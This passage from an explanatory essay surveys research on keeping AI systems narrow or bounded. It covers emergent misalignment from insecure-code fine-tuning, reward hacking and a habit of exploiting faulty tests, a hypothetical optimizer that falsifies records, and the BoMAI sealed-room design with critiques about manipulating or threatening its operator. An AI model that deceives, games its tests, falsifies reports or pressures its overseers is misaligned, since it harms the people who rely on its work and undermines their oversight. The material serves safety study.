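The reward stayed the same through all six stages, but earning it became harder each time the other team improved. The variety of the layouts mattered too. When Baker and colleagues randomized them less, fewer of the stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for simpler strategies.

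The agents' abilities were still quite limited outside the game. Baker and colleagues tested them on other tasks in the same simulated world, such as navigation and building. On several of these, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or ended up doing better than agents starting from scratch, but the differences were not large. A simple reward had produced inventive strategies but nothing like general intelligence. The much broader abilities of later systems came mainly from training on text.

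### The race car and its spare seats

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues instead that strong optimization for a task strips out capabilities the task doesn't use, just as a car designed only for speed has no passenger seats because their weight would slow it down.

The argument depends on unused capacity being a disadvantage. The designer would have no reason to remove a seat that weighed nothing and took up no space. Similarly, if developers train a large general model to translate and its size doesn't affect its score, training doesn't favor erasing its knowledge of chess. Some of that knowledge may fade as training changes the network, but nothing guarantees it. The penalty for computation that Drexler recommends is one way to make unused capacity a disadvantage.

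Experiments in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) revealed two complications. The first is that a narrow skill can be very hard to learn from narrow data. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on strings of zeros and ones to classify the number of ones among certain digits as odd or even. Four simple tasks each used four digits, and a combined task used all sixteen.

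None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples. These networks probably learned to handle each group of four digits first and then combined the results. A developer who wanted only the combined skill would have had to build a network that also had the four simple skills.

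The second complication is that skills can share parts of a network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for one family. The other family often partly survived, to a degree that depended on the random numbers used to start the training. They then trained on the wanted skill with an added penalty that pushed whole groups of connections toward zero. After that they could delete more neurons, and the unwanted skill was reliably gone. This is what Drexler's condition predicts, since the unwanted skill disappeared once training penalized the network's connections.

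Michaud and colleagues describe their task as fairly contrived and point out that many narrow systems don't need broad data. A self-driving car, for example, can learn to drive without being trained on a large collection of text. But they also observe that the most competent systems in any domain are now general.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, had given a reason to expect this. People use most of the same mental faculties for nearly everything they do. If AI services also need similar faculties, he argued, merging the services into one system would probably be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining.

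Saving capacity then favors a general system over specialized ones. Suppose each of ten services needs 80 units of capacity for general abilities, such as understanding language, and 20 units for its own task. Ten separate systems take 1,000 units, while one system that shares the general part takes 80 + 200, or 280. The shared system costs more to run than any one specialist, so a company that needs only one service might still prefer the specialist, but a company that sells all ten would prefer the shared system.

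Ngo thought it plausible that specialized services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do them all. But he argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

Drexler returned to the question after GPT-4's release. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but he acknowledged that language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that a language model could readily play a dangerous one. But he maintained that his account of AI as a collection of services still fitted the facts well, because developers adapt general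 models to focused roles through prompts and further training.

Unlike the original race car, which could not carry passengers, an adapted language model usually keeps its other abilities and only tends to stick to its role. The safety argument therefore depends on that tendency, so it matters a great deal whether narrow training affects tendencies only where developers intend it to.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

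Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior in almost any area (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026). Their paper extends results they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

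The researchers then asked the model eight open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harmfulness and discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while none of the original model's were. In some answers the fine-tuned model recommended violence or crime, and in others it said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

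They compared several kinds of training data to find out what caused the change:

| Fine-tuning data | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code without explanation | About 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code | No comparable misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user openly requests, for instance for teaching | No comparable misalignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Complies with harmful requests, but no comparable misalignment elsewhere |
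| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Misaligned answers, most often when the question resembles the training format |

The comparison with openly requested code is the most informative because the flawed code was the same and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intention the answers imply. Giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies that the assistant deceives people, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it doesn't.

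The effect also appeared in a model that had never received the training companies use to make assistants helpful and safe, which therefore can't be the only cause. The misalignment grew while the model was still improving at its narrow task, so stopping the fine-tuning early was not a simple remedy.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original GPT-4o rate was 20% on the eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues caution that such questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

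*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) shows the same pattern well beyond code. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about any one of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example.

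Some of their results were milder. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that came from insecure code.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Fine-tuning on bad financial advice could teach a model to give bad advice only about money, or in general. Both solutions fit the training examples perfectly, because all of the examples are about money. The objective doesn't score answers on other subjects, so the two solutions score equally, like the 128 bridges that differed only in features nobody had specified. What the model learns then depends on which solution is easier for training to reach.

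The general solution seems to be much easier to learn than a narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed this with measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution by varying the schedule of training step sizes while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. They wanted a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere. They found none, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they collected more answers. They tested only one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution may still exist that their schedules didn't reach.

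Training may favor the general solution partly because the model already contains some of what that solution needs. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and online argument has had to predict the words of many unpleasant characters. Strengthening one of those characters may take a smaller change than learning a new rule that applies only to finance.

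Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. A 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this shared part throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing.

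Blocking it also removed the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the intervention didn't produce a narrowly bad model. One of the original contrasts also didn't appear in Nadaf's models. Models trained on openly requested insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the unexplained kind. The role of implied intention is therefore less certain in smaller models than the GPT-4o experiments suggest.

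The training method can determine which solution a model learns. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the insecure code in two ways. Low-rank tuning, a common and inexpensive method, restricts how the network can change, and 3.4% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. Full tuning on the same data, which can change every parameter freely, led to 0.3%. They describe the misaligned persona as a shortcut that lowers the loss when the method leaves the model little room to learn the task directly, and that becomes redundant when there is more room.

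This result counts against the race-car argument. Low-rank tuning limits the capacity of the change made to the model, not the capacity of the finished model. Here it favored reusing a general tendency the model already had. The pattern doesn't hold for all data. Full tuning on bad medical advice made about 24% of answers misaligned, and steering the model away from the persona during that training raised the figure to about 50%. Drake and Eberstadt studied only one family of models and ran some experiments only once.

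*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines when a learned habit stays where developers put it. It cites a case at OpenAI in which training rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona, and the chatbot then began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, teaching two small language models four habits under 15 different opening prompts. The habits included mentioning goblins, agreeing with users' wrong solutions and exploiting faulty tests. They measured narrowness as

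rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

If a model mentions goblins in 90% of its answers under the training prompt and in 20% elsewhere, the habit has a narrowness of 70 points. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The further a prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its usual state before training, the narrower the habit tended to be afterward, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. The researchers also reduced this distance by training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt much as it did by default. The narrowness of agreeing with wrong solutions under that prompt then fell from 26.0 points to 5.6.

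Zhao and colleagues also tried to keep training narrow by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. When a narrow and a broad solution would otherwise score equally, the penalty favors the narrow one because it penalizes changes elsewhere, much as Drexler would penalize effects outside the task. Developers must already find the reference persona's behavior acceptable, because the penalty preserves bad habits as well as good ones.

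## What does each restriction stop, alone and combined?

A restriction changes an optimizer's choice only if it rules out the best-scoring plan or makes that plan score worse than another, so its effect depends on which other restrictions are already in place.

### An invented parcel company

Suppose an invented delivery company tells an AI system to minimize the number of late parcels in its daily records, which now stands at ten. The system can carry out one of four plans:

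| Plan | Late parcels in the records | What the plan requires |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the vans' routes | 6 | Control of the routes |
| Postpone the promised delivery times | 3 | Write access to the schedule |
| Hire outside couriers | 2 | Knowledge of couriers and a way to order them |
| Falsify the records | 0 | Write access to the records |

Of the four plans, the company wants better routes. Postponement doesn't get parcels to anyone sooner, couriers cost more than the company earns, and falsification changes only the records. These drawbacks don't affect the score, so a system that knows all four plans will falsify the records.

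A narrower goal doesn't help. If the company counts only medical parcels, falsification still scores zero, and no plan can score lower. Another plan might now tie with it. For example, hiring couriers also scores zero if the two parcels that couriers deliver late contain shoes.

Without write access to the records, the system can't falsify them, so it hires couriers instead. If it also doesn't know that couriers exist, it postpones the promised times, but only until it learns about couriers, perhaps from a customer's email. If it loses write access to the schedule as well, its best remaining plan is to find better routes.

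Two of these three restrictions look useless when tested alone. The system still falsifies the records if it can't change the schedule or if it doesn't know about couriers. Across the eight possible combinations of restrictions, including none, the system falsifies the records in four, hires couriers in two, postpones delivery times in one and improves the routes in one.

The company could instead let the system keep write access but penalize it twenty points for false records. Falsifying records would then score 20 and hiring couriers 2, so the system would hire couriers, as it does without write access. But the penalty works only because somebody foresaw falsification. If the system instead deleted the records of late parcels, it would create no false records and score zero. Without write access, it could not falsify or delete records.

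The charge also depends on an auditor detecting the false records. If that happens with probability p, falsification scores 20p on average, which is better than the couriers' 2 whenever p is below 10%. But a system that keeps its write access can still correct mistakes in the records, which the company may need it to do.

A short horizon removes the incentive for actions whose benefits come too late to count, including actions the designers never thought of. If the score covers only today's parcels and couriers need two days' notice, the system gains nothing by hiring couriers. The short horizon doesn't affect falsifying a record, because that takes only a second.

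### Diagrams of incentives

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a general way to find out what a system has a reason to control. They draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decision, its score and everything else that matters. An arrow means one item directly affects another. An arrow into the decision means the system has that information when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

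In the parcel example, four paths lead from the decision to the score:

- decision → routes → arrival times → score
- decision → couriers → arrival times → score
- decision → promised times → score
- decision → edits to the records → score

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X by imagining that the decision could affect X and nothing else. If the choice of decision would still matter to the score, the system has an incentive to control X. More exactly, there must be a decision d for which every optimal strategy satisfies

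average of U(X_d) ≠ average of U,

given what the system has observed. U is the score under the strategy. U(X_d) is the score if X takes the value that d would give it, while everything else responds to the decision the strategy actually makes.

Their theorem is that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. Without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are, but a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. For instance, if couriers were as slow as the company's own vans, the system would have no reason to hire them.

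*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) points out that a system can't cause an outcome X, intentionally or otherwise, if no path leads from its decision to X. If a designer cuts only the link between X and the score, the system loses its reason to control X but may still affect it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second kind of cut with a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may have a reason to manipulate opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase the reward.

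The new objective is still a single number, and the system shows the same kinds of posts to the same person, so it could still change that person's opinions by accident. Everitt and colleagues say that their definition leaves out side effects, even those that every optimal strategy produces. In the parcel example, the best routes might send more vans past a school, which would increase the noise there even though the system would have no incentive to control it.

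The restrictions cut different links:

| Restriction | Link it cuts | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower objective | From the omitted features to the score | Other parcels no longer count, but edits to medical records do |
| Shorter horizon | From later events to the score | Couriers who arrive in two days no longer help |
| Fewer actions | From the decision to whatever the action changed | The system can't edit the records |
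| Less knowledge | None in the world, but one in the system's own model | The system doesn't consider couriers |
| Closed environment | Between the stated set of things and everything outside it | A simulator of vans and streets contains no records to edit |

The penalty for false records leaves the original path from the edits to the score in place and adds a second one. The edits improve the score through the original path and worsen it through the new one, and the diagram can't show which effect is larger. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't compare the strength of incentives.

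An optimizer needs only one intact path. If a designer cuts nine of ten paths and the tenth still leads to a score of zero, the optimizer's best score doesn't change. A variable can also lie on several paths. Suppose the parcel system can't edit the records but can email a clerk who can. A path then runs from the system's decision through the email and the clerk to the records, which gives the system an incentive to ask the clerk for false entries. Similarly, the read-only tests in ImpossibleBench left models with other ways to cheat.

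A shorter horizon can remove many incentives at once. Farquhar and colleagues applied the same criterion to MONA, their method of training one step at a time. An ordinary reinforcement learner choosing an action can have an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA limits this incentive to the next state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

Diagrams also help designers decide what information to withhold from a system. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this invented population, race affects which school a student attends, and the quality of the school affects grades, but gender has no effect on them. The best predictions will therefore respond to race, even though the system never receives it, and can ignore gender. Withholding the name of the high school removes the response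 to race but will probably make the predictions less accurate.

The method requires the designer to know the causal links. Everitt and colleagues think this is easier than it sounds because many of the links follow from how people design the system and its objective. The parcel system's write access follows from its design, but nobody would have drawn an arrow from the laboratory's computers to the output of Layzell's evolved circuits. Relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in causal diagrams, as when the parcel system first learns about couriers.

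### A short horizon in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a system that combines a short horizon with a closed environment, and prove a result about the combination. People can ask BoMAI to do any task whose results an operator can judge, so it isn't narrow in the usual sense. "Unambitious" means that it doesn't seek power in the outside world.

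BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives zero reward for every remaining step. It chooses its actions to maximize only the reward for the current episode.

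Suppose an episode has ten steps, each worth a reward of up to 1. A system that satisfies the operator throughout can earn up to 10. If it persuades the operator to leave after the third step and seize a power station on its behalf, it earns at most 3, because the episode's rewards are final by the time the operator acts.

The argument needs both restrictions. If the room were open, BoMAI could affect the outside world during an episode, for instance by hiring someone to take over the operator's keyboard. If BoMAI's horizon covered many episodes, it could persuade the operator to do something outside that would raise its later rewards. Together, the sealed room and short horizon prevent BoMAI from using the outside world to increase the rewards it is trying to maximize.

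This is true of the real setup, but BoMAI has to learn how the world works. It starts with an enormous set of candidate models, each a computer program that predicts the operator's replies and rewards. It updates each model's probability as evidence arrives, then plans each episode with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The mentor does this less often as BoMAI expects to learn less from the mentor.

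A model of the world can fit everything that has happened so far and still include a causal path that doesn't exist. Cohen and colleagues imagine two models, one in which the reward is the number the operator types and another in which it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all the evidence. Under the second, however, BoMAI might get a higher reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside that later alters the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee safe behavior.

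They deal with this through the probabilities that BoMAI assigns at the start. Each model has a limited amount of memory for calculations during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. The starting probability of a model with ℓ cells of episode memory is proportional to

β^ℓ,

where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce a model's starting probability by a factor of 1,024. If β is 0.1, they reduce it by a factor of ten billion.

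The penalty favors models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Such a model can work out what happened outside after the episode ends. A model in which outside events affect the current reward must work them out before predicting that reward, so it needs episode memory for them.

### The assumptions behind the result

The proof that BoMAI becomes capable assumes that BoMAI's candidates include the true environment and the mentor's true strategy, which Cohen and colleagues call *prior support*. Under this assumption, BoMAI's expected reward in each episode eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, apart from a shortfall that shrinks toward zero. Cohen and colleagues conjecture that it will do far better than that.

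Prior support, the requirement that the set of candidates is certain to include the true environment, also makes the system impossible to build. The set would have to include simulations of the whole world, so Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "wildly intractable". They offer it as a theoretical ideal that might guide practical designs, as the theory of perfect play guided chess programs.

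A model is benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious adds the *space requirements* assumption, which is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more episode memory than a perfectly accurate model. The theorem is that the probability of BoMAI planning with benign models in every episode after some point approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

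The proof depends mostly on the space requirements assumption. Without it, the proof shows only that BoMAI will eventually settle on a model that uses no more episode memory than the true one. Such a model could still contain a path through the outside world if a compact summary of that world were accurate enough. The assumption is that no such summary exists.

Cohen and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this assumption. Among programs that scored above average on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modeling a bigger system takes more memory, but those environments were far simpler than a room with a person in it, and none of the programs had to determine whether the outside world affected its reward. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison as a sign that researchers can test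 the assumption.

The result also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the room is sealed. Cohen and colleagues propose a design that blocks all known ways for information to travel.

Finally, the theorem gives no guarantee about how BoMAI behaves before it settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could also teach it this during the early episodes. A commenter on an earlier draft, in the online discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, objected that a guarantee about behavior in the limit is easier to get than the protection people want. A model loses probability each time it predicts wrongly, so BoMAI would eventually drop an inaccurate model anyway, but perhaps only after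 acting on it.

### What the sealed room leaves open

Nothing in the design stops BoMAI from influencing the operator in the room. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize errors. They suggest using later episodes to look for faults. For example, if a proposed cancer treatment fails, researchers can return with what they have learned, ask for another proposal, and then ask for the best argument against it.

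Wei Dai, one of the main critics in the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discussion, replied that the argument against a proposal would also be chosen to sound good. The researchers might have to ask for a rebuttal, then a rebuttal of that, and so on through a rapidly growing number of branches. Dai also gave an example of the door rule causing an error. If an operator describes symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because leaving for the hospital would end the episode.

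Dai's most serious objection was about side effects. BoMAI's easiest way to get high rewards might be to persuade the operator of a world view that calls for great generosity toward BoMAI. The operator might then leave the room and spread that view to other people, even though BoMAI would have no incentive to make that happen.

Cohen answered that something as extreme as a worldwide catastrophe is unlikely unless a system is optimizing for it. This seems reasonable for any one unplanned effect. It is less reassuring for a system that many people consult every day. People consult BoMAI to take ideas out of the room, so each visit is another chance for a harmful idea to get out.

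BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than wrong answers, but not extremely dangerous. BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This defense works only if the operator knows which actions would serve the threat.

### Two attempts to define a bounded system

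Cohen and colleagues' theorem is precise, but it applies to a system that nobody can build. Others have tried to describe, much less precisely, bounded systems that developers could build now or fairly soon.

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz defines a bounded AI system as one that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints that prevent serious damage there. He is looking for an alternative in case people neither slow AI development nor learn in time how to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe.

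To apply the definition, a developer asks how large the system's effects can be inside and outside the domain, and how easily people can interrupt them in each case. The system counts as bounded if the developer can infer from the answers that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. The larger or less certain the possible effects are, the more confident the developer must be of stopping them in time.

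The proposal rests on a conjecture that there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of abilities. A system in this zone would be capable enough in some ways to provide the main benefits of superintelligence, but too limited in others to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as an example of a system that is already bounded. It has been very useful to biologists and can't cause a worldwide disaster on its own.

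A harder example is an AI laboratory assistant that searches for drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It needs to understand the scientific literature, search the internet and design experiments. It must not be good at modeling human psychology or have the engineering skill to copy itself to other computers. A person or a conventional program checks each experiment for safety before the assistant runs it. This design combines limited knowledge with a check on actions, so that if one restriction fails, the other is still in place.

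In some of the other examples, the required and forbidden abilities are hard to separate. A programming agent must be able to write good software but unable to insert security flaws deliberately. But anyone who understands a flaw well enough to avoid it probably understands it well enough to insert it, so limiting the agent's abilities won't be enough. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring its benefits are hard to separate from those that cause damage. By this standard, software for life-critical systems, medical research and psychotherapy are high-risk.

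A commenter on the post objected more broadly that, with current knowledge, it seems hard to get very good reasoning in a narrow domain without good general reasoning. This agrees with Ngo's argument that different services draw on the same faculties. On the other side, Mateusz argues that a model can have one ability and lack another. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe, even after an explanation. Nobody had designed this gap as a safeguard, though, and it was found in one early reasoning model. Mateusz admits that it isn't clear how long such gaps will last.

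The definition also states the goal without giving a way to reach it. To give the four answers, a developer must already know the limits of the system's effects, which is the difficult part. Mateusz accepts that this excludes poorly understood domains with large risks, such as automating research on AI safety as a whole. The post stresses that the limits that matter are those of the complete system, including its tools and any monitoring.

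*Domain-limited optimization*, by Dovetail, a research group that wants to turn arguments about AI risk into theorems, begins with a mathematical idea. An optimizer may push the world toward its goal along only some of the dimensions in which the world can vary, however hard it pushes along those. If four numbers describe the parcel company (the length of its routes, its promised times, its use of couriers and its edits to the records), a domain-limited system might optimize only the first. Dovetail hypothesizes that people could safely build very powerful optimizers this way.

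Dovetail compares this to electricity. A power line carries enough energy to do great harm, but engineers understand wires well enough to know the energy will stay inside them. The group hopes a similar theory could show that a strong optimizer is the kind of system whose optimization stays within its domain.

Engineers can trust insulation because they can measure voltage and find the voltage at which a material fails. Optimization has no agreed unit, and nobody has a comparable rating for how much of it a boundary around an optimizer can withstand. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* says that its problems don't yet have well-defined criteria for success and that finding the right definitions is part of the work.

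Defining a small domain by its number of dimensions doesn't limit the size of the effects. A central bank that sets a single interest rate, for example, changes the mortgages and wages of millions of people. The definition allows large side effects if the domain includes only what the optimizer tries to control, but if it includes everything the optimizer affects, almost no useful system has a small domain, because people use the results.

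Dovetail also notes that some optimizers may be domain-limited only temporarily, through metastability. A metastable system stays in one state for a long time although a more stable state exists. Diamond, for example, would be more stable as graphite, but at room temperature it changes so slowly that nobody needs to plan for it. Dovetail says such periods are often extremely long, but that metastability is not well understood. The parcel system's ignorance of couriers is also a temporary limit, which a single email could end.
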